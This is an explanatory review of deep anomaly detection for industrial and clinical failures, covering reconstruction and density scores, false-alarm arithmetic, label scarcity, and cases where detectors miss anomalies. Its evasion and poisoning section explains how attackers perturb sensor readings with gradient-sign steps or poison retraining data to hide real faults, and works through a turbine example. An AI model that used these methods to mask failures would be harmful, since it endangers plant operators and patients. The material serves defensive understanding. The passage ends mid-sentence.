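# Deep anomaly detection for rare medical and industrial failures, and its exposure to adversarial inputs

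## How deep anomaly detectors work and how inputs can deceive them

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ considerably from what is normal for a person, machine or process. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, hospitals to notice illness, and operators of turbines, power plants and data centres to notice equipment that may be about to fail. Deep anomaly detection uses neural networks, which are models made of many layers of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network fits the data.

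*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of observations under normal operation and τ is a small number. Nobody knows p⁺ for a real patient or turbine, so a detector has to use recorded data to approximate it, or at least the edge of the region where it is high. This approach suits failure prediction because records of normal operation are plentiful and records of failure are scarce.

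Some anomalies are harder to detect than others. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds found in production forecasts at the French electricity company EDF. The first is a single value far outside the range of the whole series, the second is a value that would be normal at another hour but is abnormal when it occurs, and the third is a run of values that look normal individually but are abnormal as a sequence. A fixed alarm limit on a sensor catches the first kind but tends to miss the other two, which is the main reason to learn a model of normal behaviour.

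### From healthy data to an alarm

*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applied a program called EnergyFaultDetector to the units that pass heat from a district network into buildings. The program follows the usual sequence.

Training begins with records of healthy operation. Someone has to remove the faults, repairs and shutdowns, which requires knowing when they happened. For this reason, *CARE to Compare* (2024), a public dataset from 36 wind turbines, labels every data point based on the turbine's status. The cleaning is rarely perfect. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while its owner was collecting "normal" data. They write such a training set as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of contamination.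 As η increases, the learned boundary of normality expands to include more anomalies.

The program then trains an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder f compresses a set of readings x into a shorter code, and the decoder g rebuilds the readings from the code. Training adjusts the weights until g(f(x)) matches x as closely as possible on the healthy records. Ruff and colleagues point out that without some restriction, the best solution would be to copy the input straight to the output, and the network would learn nothing. With a short code, the network can keep its errors low only by using regularities in the healthy data, such as a temperature that rises with load. Engineers call the trained network a normal behaviour model.

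For each new set of readings the model produces an anomaly score, the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ||x − g(f(x))||²

The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the real readings and the rebuilt ones. The EnergyFaultDetector instead uses the square root of the average squared difference. Readings that follow the patterns the model has learned come out nearly unchanged and score low, while readings that break those patterns should score high.

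A small invented example makes this concrete. Three sensors on a wind turbine measure power output, bearing temperature and oil temperature. Each is on a scale where 0 is its healthy average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On a healthy turbine the three rise and fall together, so the autoencoder can compress them into a single number, their average, and rebuild them by repeating that number three times. In a busy, healthy hour the sensors read 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 1.0, the differences are 0, −0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 0.02. Suppose that 99% of healthy hours score below 0.5, and that the operator sets the threshold there. Later the following readings come in:

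| Sensor | Reading | Reconstruction | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power output | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Bearing temperature | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Oil temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| **Score** | | | | **1.68** |

The score is more than three times the threshold because a hot bearing is unusual at low power. Each reading is within 1.3 standard deviations of its average, so an ordinary limit on each sensor would not have raised an alarm.

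Real detectors use more sensors and usually analyze readings over a period of time. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses simulated jet-engine data, averages the squared error over every sensor and time step in a sliding window. It sets the threshold at the mean of its training errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation, such as 2.5. The EnergyFaultDetector sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of its training scores.

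One percent of the training readings exceed a threshold set at the 99th percentile. A machine that reports every ten minutes produces 144 readings a day, so a healthy one would exceed the threshold once or twice a day. The EnergyFaultDetector therefore looks for persistent anomalies, using a counter that rises by one with each anomaly during expected normal operation, falls by one when a reading looks normal, and stays the same during events such as maintenance.

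Setting the threshold requires a judgement about the harm done by missed faults and false alarms. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tried the 95th and 99th percentiles of healthy scores and describes the threshold as something to tune using operational feedback, since a lower one catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest a strict notion of normality where missing a case would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, and a looser one where a monitoring system processes so much data that false alarms would overwhelm its users.

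People also have to review the alarms a detector raises. At EDF, a system called TAMIS compares the 48 half-hourly values forecast for the next day with three years of history, ranks the results, and mails only the highest-ranked anomalies to a list of experts to avoid overloading them. TAMIS is not a deep model. Vautier and colleagues needed a system that runs on ordinary processors, gives experts a reason for each alert, and handles missing values that carry meaning, and they judged that these requirements ruled out many deep methods.

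### Other ways to score a reading

Reconstruction error is the most common anomaly score, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports that the vast majority of deep detectors use it. The score relies on the network reconstructing anomalies poorly, which does not always happen. The main alternatives rely on different assumptions.

A forecasting detector predicts the next value of a series from its past values and uses the size of the error as the anomaly score. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) lists recurrent and convolutional networks, two standard designs for sequences, among the models that do this. The approach relies on anomalies being harder to predict than normal values. Forecasting may catch different anomalies from reconstruction. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies* mentions values that are wrong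 for their context in a rapidly changing series, and these could be hard to forecast but still easy to reconstruct.

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, drops both rebuilding and prediction. A network φ turns each observation into a point in a learned space, and training pulls the points for the n training observations towards a centre c by minimising their average squared distance from it:

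(1/n) Σ ||φ(xᵢ) − c||²

The score of a new observation is its distance from the center c. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) describes the outcome of training as a compact hypersphere, a ball in many dimensions, around the normal samples. A network that sends every input to c achieves a perfect training loss of zero but detects nothing, so designers have to block that solution, for example by restricting the architecture or adding a reconstruction term.

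Density methods estimate p⁺(x) itself. The score is typically −log p(x), which is high where the estimated density is low. The simplest version fits a single bell-shaped distribution, and its score amounts to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to how much the quantities usually vary, individually and together. The EnergyFaultDetector can also use this distance to summarise its reconstruction errors, but the covariances it requires become hard to estimate with many sensors. More generally, Ruff and colleagues note that the amount of data classic density estimators need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A detector also doesn't need the full density, because an alarm depends only on which side of a single boundary the input falls.

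The families overlap in practice. One method in the survey by *Detecting the Undetectable*, DAGMM, trains an autoencoder and a density model together.

### Detectors that never saw a failure, and predictors that did

All of these methods can work from healthy data alone, whereas a supervised failure predictor needs examples labeled healthy or faulty and looks for the boundary that best separates them. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) compares the two approaches on helicopter engines, using an autoencoder that flags large reconstruction errors and a classifier trained on data with each time step labeled "Normal" or "Fault".

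The literature often uses "anomaly detection" for both anomaly detectors and classifiers trained on known faults. Ruff and colleagues list a "supervised anomaly detection" setting, but add that when the labelled examples represent both normal and anomalous data well, the problem is strictly ordinary classification. They doubt that labelled anomalies are often representative, since anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly and a collection of past faults covers only some of the possibilities. A classifier's good result on known faults is therefore weak evidence that it will catch a fault nobody has recorded. An anomaly detector may catch an unfamiliar fault, but it also flags unfamiliar conditions that are harmless. Ruff and colleagues report that adding even a few labelled anomalies to mostly unlabelled data can improve detection significantly.

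### Recall, precision and AUC

*Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) tested an autoencoder on 17 drills, holding each one out of training in turn. Each drill contributed a stable phase and a phase of critical wear.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical wear (17 phases) | 17 | 0 |
| Stable operation (17 phases) | 8 | 9 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector catches, here 17 of 17, or 1.00. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 17 of 25, or 0.68. Recall does not count the eight false alarms, which occurred in nearly half of the stable phases. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection* calls these eight "early warnings" and argues that the cautious threshold is justified because an unneeded inspection costs less than a breakdown. That is reasonable for a drill, but half of the phases in this test were failures, a far larger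 share than most machines have in service, and precision falls as real failures become rarer.

Recall and precision depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold, does not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC means that the detector ranks cases well, but its alarms at a given threshold can still be poor. If two anomalies score 1.68 and 0.40, and three normal cases score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches one of the two anomalies and raises one false alarm, so recall and precision are both only 0.5.

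### Evasion and poisoning

None of the steps above checks whether a reading is true. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes adversarial attacks as manipulations of input data that deceive a model without changing the model. In one of its examples, researchers altered medical scans in ways no radiologist could see, and the changes led models to a wrong diagnosis.

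*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack changes the data that a finished model receives. A poisoning attack happens during training, most often by inserting or altering training data. For an anomaly detector, poisoning amounts to deliberately raising the contamination share η, with the attacker choosing which anomalies to add. In the turbine example, training records with a hot bearing at low power could teach the network to rebuild that combination, or could push up the 99th percentile that serves as the threshold, and a real fault might then pass as normal. Industrial plants are vulnerable to this because operators often retrain their detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with slow drift in the signals.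 Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls some sensors during retraining can prepare the detector to overlook a later attack.

The threat also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and value white-box tests mainly as a measure of the worst case. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an adversarial input built against one model often deceives another trained for the same task.

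An attacker may want to hide a real failure or cause a false alarm. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a rule that outputs 1, an alarm, when the score f(x) exceeds a threshold γ, and 0 otherwise. The attacker must therefore lower a real anomaly's score to γ or below to hide it, or raise a healthy input's score above γ to cause a false alarm. False alarms can also do harm, by stopping a machine needlessly or teaching staff to ignore the system. Liu and colleagues use "evasion" only for hiding an anomaly and call the forced false alarm an availability attack. In the broader sense of a manipulated input that changes a deployed model's output, evasion covers both.

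### The gradient-sign formula

The textbook example of an adversarial input comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇L lists, for each input value, how quickly the loss would grow if that value rose a little. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the step size, so every value moves by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, which changes the plus sign to a minus and takes a single step of gradient descent to lower the loss for an output the attacker chooses.

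Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average magnitude m and adds the results. A step of ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 1,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the sum moves by 1. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.03, so a model that copes well with noisy data can still fail against a deliberate change. In their 2014 tests on handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

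Those were classifiers, but an anomaly score built from a neural network also has a gradient. If L is the score, the plus sign raises it, towards a false alarm, and the minus sign lowers it, towards a missed failure. In the turbine example, a white-box attacker who controlled all three readings and shifted each by half a standard deviation would cut the score from 1.68 to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5. Random shifts of the same size would raise the score to 2.18 on average. Half a standard deviation is a large shift, needed here because small shifts to only three readings add up to little.

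The step size ε is a natural measure for images but suits signals over time less well, because sliding a curve slightly along the time axis changes nearly every value while preserving its shape. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, such a distortion raises the ordinary distance between two series from 0.2 to 1.4. They prefer dynamic time warping, which aligns the two series before adding up the remaining differences.

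Attacking sensors also involves limits that editing an image does not, because pixels can be changed independently while physical readings often depend on one another. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three electricity meters on a branching line, where the current through the first must equal the sum of the currents through the other two. If the true readings are 10, 6 and 4 amperes and a gradient step adds 0.1 to each, the first meter shows 10.1 while the others add up to 10.2, and a routine check for bad data can catch the mismatch without any machine learning. Li and colleagues add that an attacker usually reaches only some of the sensors, can neither read nor change the rest, and has to finish within one sampling period. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about network security, where attack methods borrowed from images tend to produce inputs that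 could not occur in practice. Even so, in simulations of a power grid and a water treatment system, Li and colleagues found altered readings that obeyed the physical constraints and significantly degraded the models.

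## Why rare failures leave few labels and many false alarms

Examples labelled as failures are scarce for several reasons, and collecting data for longer fixes only some of them.

### Where the labels go missing

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) notes that defects in mass manufacturing can easily fall below 1% of items. In a public dataset of 1.18 million examples from a Bosch production line, 0.6% are defective. Factories also inspect products during production, so the end of the line, where many tests have to take place, is one of the hardest points at which to collect defects. Power and railway systems fail rarely and wear out slowly, so a training set that covers a limited period may contain no faults at all, as *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection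 under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2024) points out.

Engineers usually repair a machine before it breaks down, so few records run all the way to failure. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) calls this shortage of run-to-failure data the greatest single threat to predictive maintenance. If an engineer replaces a working pump after 8,000 hours, nobody learns whether it would have lasted another 100 hours or another 10,000. Statisticians call such a record censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns that treating censored records as failures biases the estimates, as does discarding them.

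In hospitals, acting on a correct prediction can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the record shows an alarm followed by no event, so a correct alarm counts as a false one. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, a model's apparent recall was off by about 40% and its apparent precision by about 65%, although the model had not changed. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give clean labels, but it could put those patients at risk once staff rely on the system.

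The bias can also run the other way. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, so the hospital withholds a machine that oxygenates the blood. The patient dies, and the death goes into the data for the next version of the model, which predicts an even lower chance of survival.

When a failure occurs, someone has to decide when it began. A repair log may show when a crew replaced a bearing, but the bearing could have been wearing for weeks. Even the detailed labels in *CARE to Compare* depend partly on judgement about when a fault began. With turbine readings taken every ten minutes, moving the start a week earlier changes the labels of 1,008 readings from healthy to faulty.

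Expert labels are hard to obtain, and experts disagree. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* needed doctors to label 300 intensive-care notes and found recruitment very difficult because of their workload. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow who had graded the same 60 cases from A, relatively stable, to E, severely unstable. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. The average agreement between pairs of models was only 0.255, so the choice of expert had a large effect on what the model learned.

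Many labels exist but stay private. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, explain that contracts, regulation and competition often stop industrial companies from sharing operating data, and that this data could reveal that a site's machines fail unusually often. Sharing also cannot supply examples of a failure that has never happened. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) describes collecting enough samples of every possible fault in a complex safety-critical system, such as an aircraft engine, as infeasible.

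### The base-rate calculation

Rarity also determines how many alarms are real. Let p be the share of observations that are faulty, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of healthy observations that raise an alarm. Out of all observations, a share pr are faulty and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − p)f are healthy and raise one anyway. Bayes' rule divides the real alarms by all alarms:

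precision = P(fault | alarm) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the ratio of real to false alarms is close to pr/f. At least half of the alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate f is no higher than about pr, which is at most the fault rate p.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a computer security paper, is the standard statement of this problem for alarm systems. Its introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. A positive result therefore means about a 1% chance of disease. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

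Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each, so p is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. He concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms. He assumed these frequencies, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

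A wind turbine read every ten minutes gives 52,560 readings a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector raises about 53 false alarms per turbine each year, or 5,256 across a farm of 100 turbines. If the farm has five real faults that year and the detector catches all of them, with one alarm each, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

The same detector can look useless or tolerable depending on what counts as an alarm. If each fault lasts two weeks and the detector flags half of the readings in that time, it produces 5,040 correct alarms and about 5,246 false ones, so precision per reading is 49%. The first count is closer to the truth for the maintenance crew, because the correct alarms all come from five faults, while the false ones, if they occur at random, are scattered over the whole farm and the whole year.

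Staff may stop responding long before they have checked 5,000 alarms. Axelsson cites studies suggesting that most plant operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeats an old warning from physical security that guards used to false alarms tend to be lax about a real intruder.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Many false alarms are brief compared with real faults, so industrial alarm systems use a delay-timer, which raises an alarm only after n consecutive readings cross the threshold. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) works out how much this delays detection. Suppose readings are independent, and each crosses the threshold with probability f when the machine is healthy and q during a fault. The chance that n healthy readings in a row all cross is then fⁿ, and the average wait for n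 crossings in a row during a fault is (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ) readings. The table applies these formulas to the 100 turbines, counting the delay from the first faulty reading.

| Readings in a row | False alarms a year | Average delay if q = 0.5 | Average delay if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,256 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2 | about 5 | 50 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| 3 | about 0.005 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 25 hours 40 minutes |

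Requiring a second reading to confirm each alarm removes 99.9% of the false alarms. It delays detection most for faint faults, which cross the threshold only occasionally, and early faults are often faint. A day's delay may not matter for a bearing that wears out over months, but it would make the rule useless for a patient whose blood pressure is about to collapse.

The figures in the second column are too optimistic for most real machines. Adnan and colleagues assume that each reading is independent of the one before, but a heatwave or an unusual operating mode can keep a healthy turbine over its threshold for hours. Suppose half of all false crossings are followed immediately by another. The 5,256 crossings then form about 2,628 separate runs, of which 1,314 last at least two readings and 657 at least three. Requiring three consecutive crossings before an alarm would still leave more than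 100 false alarms for every real fault.

Raising the threshold is another way to lower f, but it also reduces recall. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) trained a failure predictor on failure-free simulations of ship systems from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. The number of false alarms dropped sharply only at one of the higher thresholds tested.

### How little ten failures can show

A detector that catches nine of ten failures has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be much lower. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true values that are compatible with the result. For x failures caught out of n, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives its 95% limits as

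lower = Beta⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1)  and  upper = Beta⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. For nine out of ten, the interval runs from 55% to 99.7%. At the lower limit, a detector that misses almost half of all failures would still catch nine or more out of ten in one test out of 40. A perfect score does not settle the matter either. The drill study mentioned earlier caught 17 of 17 critical phases, and the interval for that result starts at 80%.

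The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a range of 71% to 109% for nine out of ten, but recall cannot exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee at least the stated coverage but are often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, a common compromise, gives 60% to 98%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the sample size for recall is the number of real positives, so more healthy data does not make the estimate more precise. With 30 positives and a recall of 88%, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 90% takes roughly 138 failures. The 100 turbines have five faults a year between them, so collecting that many would take almost 28 years. The false-alarm rate is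 much easier to measure because there are millions of healthy readings, although readings from the same few weeks may all reflect the same weather.

### Remedies and their prices

Training on normal data alone avoids the need for failure labels, but it ignores any failure examples the operator has. Wheat and colleagues tested how many faulty examples are needed before training on them improves detection. They ran 14 detectors on simulated data, mostly with 0.5% of the training examples faulty. In the harder version, with ten features, five faulty examples among 1,000 were too few for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, whose AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.92. A simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest healthy examples reached 0.95 to 0.98. With 50 faulty examples among 10,000, the best method was XGBOD, which passes the scores of several anomaly detectors to a classifier.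 They put the threshold at around 30 to 50 faulty examples and found that extra healthy examples usually added little.

Those figures probably overstate how well the methods that use labels perform, because the training and test faults came from the same simulated distribution. They also don't show an advantage for deep networks in particular, since Deep SVDD at its default settings did no better than guessing. Training only on normal data is also vulnerable to poisoning, which Axelsson listed as a problem for anomaly detectors in 2000.

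Reweighting makes each failure count for more during training, so that a classifier cannot do well by calling everything healthy. With five failures among 1,000 examples, giving the two classes equal weight means counting each failure 199 times. This adds no information about what failures look like, and one wrong label among the failures does as much damage as 199 among the healthy examples. Wheat and colleagues warn that classifiers in this position tend to overfit, memorising the few failures instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new ones.

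Engineers can also create failure data by damaging equipment on purpose or simulating the damage. *Digital Twin-Driven Communication-Efficient Federated Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT* (2026) favours digital twins, computer models of particular machines, because they can generate large datasets without the cost of real breakdowns. But some defects are hard to reproduce, and Wheat and colleagues point out that artificial defects cannot fully replace real data if the two are distributed differently. Engineers also have to know which defect to create, so the method does little for failures nobody has anticipated.

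Pooling data from many machines or hospitals gives a model more real failures to learn from. Where sites will not share records, federated learning lets each one train on its own data and send only model updates to a central server. Hernandez and colleagues warn that these updates can still leak sensitive information. Their method adds random noise to each update, which limits how much anyone can infer about a single record, but stronger privacy requires more noise and lowers accuracy. Sites also differ in their equipment and in how they label faults, and *Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that these differences can cause substantial problems. In *Federated Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industrial Automation* (2026), Nosrati, Uray and colleagues found no existing dataset for testing that was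 large enough, accurately labelled and free of common flaws.

Transfer learning takes a model from equipment with a history of failures and adapts it to a machine with few or none. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) argues that training a separate model for each machine is often unrealistic. Transfer is difficult because related machines may have different sensors and work under different conditions. A pattern that signals trouble on one machine may be harmless on another, and the new machine has too few failures to show that the model is wrong.

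Because expert time is scarce, experts can label a small number of well-chosen cases instead of a whole archive. Dietterich's lecture *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* describes a loop in which the detector shows an analyst its highest-ranked case, the analyst marks it as real or false, and the detector updates. False alarms thus become training data. In a cybersecurity exercise on three computers, this feedback greatly shortened the time needed to find the first malicious case. However, an analyst who reviews only the top of the list never labels a failure that the detector scored as normal, so the loop is much better at reducing false alarms than at finding missed failures.

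## What theory says a learned picture of normality can miss

Theory can predict some of the failures that a detector will score as normal, because they follow from how each score works.

### Points that an autoencoder rebuilds too well

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points far from all of its training data, so a detector that relies on reconstruction error misses them.

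The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which can only multiply its inputs by weights and add them up. Suppose that a machine has two sensors whose healthy readings are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, so every healthy point falls on the line y = x. An autoencoder whose code is a single number does best by storing the average of the two readings and repeating it, which gives the reconstruction ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2). The anomaly score is then

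s(x, y) = (x − (x + y)/2)² + (y − (x + y)/2)² = (x − y)²/2

The score depends only on the difference between the readings, however large they are.

| Readings | Code | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the detector flags (1, 0), where each reading is within its healthy range, but passes (100, 100), where both are a hundred times the healthy maximum. The three-sensor turbine detector described earlier has the same weakness, and would give a score of zero if the power output and both temperatures were all ten standard deviations above average. An ordinary limit on each sensor would catch both extreme cases, so such limits are worth keeping alongside a learned model.

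Bouman and Heskes prove the same for any number of sensors. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same solution as principal component analysis, a standard method that picks out the d directions in which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the network turns a row of readings a into aVVᵀ. Any combination of the directions, a = cVᵀ, comes back unchanged, because VᵀV is the identity matrix:

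aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

Since c can be as large as one likes, perfectly rebuilt points exist at any distance from the healthy data.

Practical detectors are non-linear, and many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units tend to stay on or off however far the readings move, so the network can behave like a linear one there. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks on artificial data with two variables. A network trained on a single cluster of 100 points reconstructed a region well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. With two clusters, there was a similar region between them. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, reconstructed distant points poorly but still had a strip of low error between two clusters.

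Autoencoders can also rebuild anomalous images more accurately than normal ones. Bouman and Heskes trained a network to compress handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s into a code of two numbers, then searched away from the normal images for codes with low errors. One code produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits, and the network rebuilt it with an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s rebuilt a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for the best normal image. A two-number code is too short to copy the input, so these results don't fit other researchers' suggestion that autoencoders rebuild anomalies because a long code lets them copy.

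The experimenters searched for these anomalies deliberately, and the network's own decoder generated them. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and sometimes the round of training. One suspicious region contained slanted 1s, which are normal. A fault that moved the readings in a random direction would almost never land exactly on the line y = x, but real faults are not random. An overload, for example, could push several linked readings up together, and the network rebuilds changes in that direction best.

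Checking the code as well as the error would help in the two-sensor example, where healthy codes lie between 0 and 1 and the code for (100, 100) is 100. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) found that variational autoencoders, which fit their codes to a chosen probability distribution, tend to place both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs in empty regions among the codes. He built new anomaly scores on this finding. Bouman and Heskes warn that measuring distance or density among the codes can miss an anomaly whose code lies close to those of normal data. The blend of 0 and 1, for example, lay where the two groups meet. They advise users to search a trained network for such points before relying on it.

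### Why a high density does not prove that an input is normal

A bell-shaped density fitted to the same two sensors would flag (100, 100), but density scores can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for each image, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. In testing, Glow assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles.

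Nalisnick and colleagues report the negative logarithm of the density in bits per dimension, so a lower figure means a higher density. For a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, new photographs of the same kind averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other types of density model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the animals and vehicles.

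Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a formula from earlier work. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q the distribution of anomalies and p the model's density:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is the average lead of normal data over anomalies. KL measures how much a distribution differs from the model, and the entropy H measures how varied a distribution is. For a good model, KL(P‖p) is almost zero, so the lead is negative if the entropy of the anomalies is lower than that of the normal data by more than KL(Q‖p). This can happen when the normal data are images of animals and vehicles and the anomalies are images of house numbers, which are simpler.

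A stuck sensor could cause the same problem. Suppose a healthy sensor produces 144 independent readings a day from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of a day's readings is a constant minus half the sum of their squares, so a typical healthy day is about 72 below the maximum. A sensor stuck at its average produces 144 zeros and reaches the maximum, so the detector gives the broken sensor its most normal score. A "typicality" test, which raises an alarm when the density is unusually high or unusually low, would catch this fault.

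Kim and Yoon's remedy adds random noise to each image before the model computes its density, with more noise for images that are less similar to stored normal examples. This restored the expected order in tests on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when the model received the noise without the image, so the comparison with stored examples probably accounted for most of the improvement.

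The reversal seems much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple density model on 47 tabular datasets. Its AUC fell below 0.5 on only one, and its average AUC of 0.86 beat those of all 13 other detectors. Their definition of a reversal also requires most other detectors to do clearly better on the same data, and none of the 47 datasets met that condition. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer variables than images, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them.

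That is encouraging for a detector that takes a few dozen sensor values at a time. Many industrial detectors take windows of time instead, and a window of 50 sensors over 144 time steps has 7,200 values, many of them closely correlated. Such data may be more like images than like the 47 datasets.

Better density models would not remove the problem entirely. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the true density depends on how someone chose to record the data. If an invertible function f converts readings from one scale to another, the density on the new scale is

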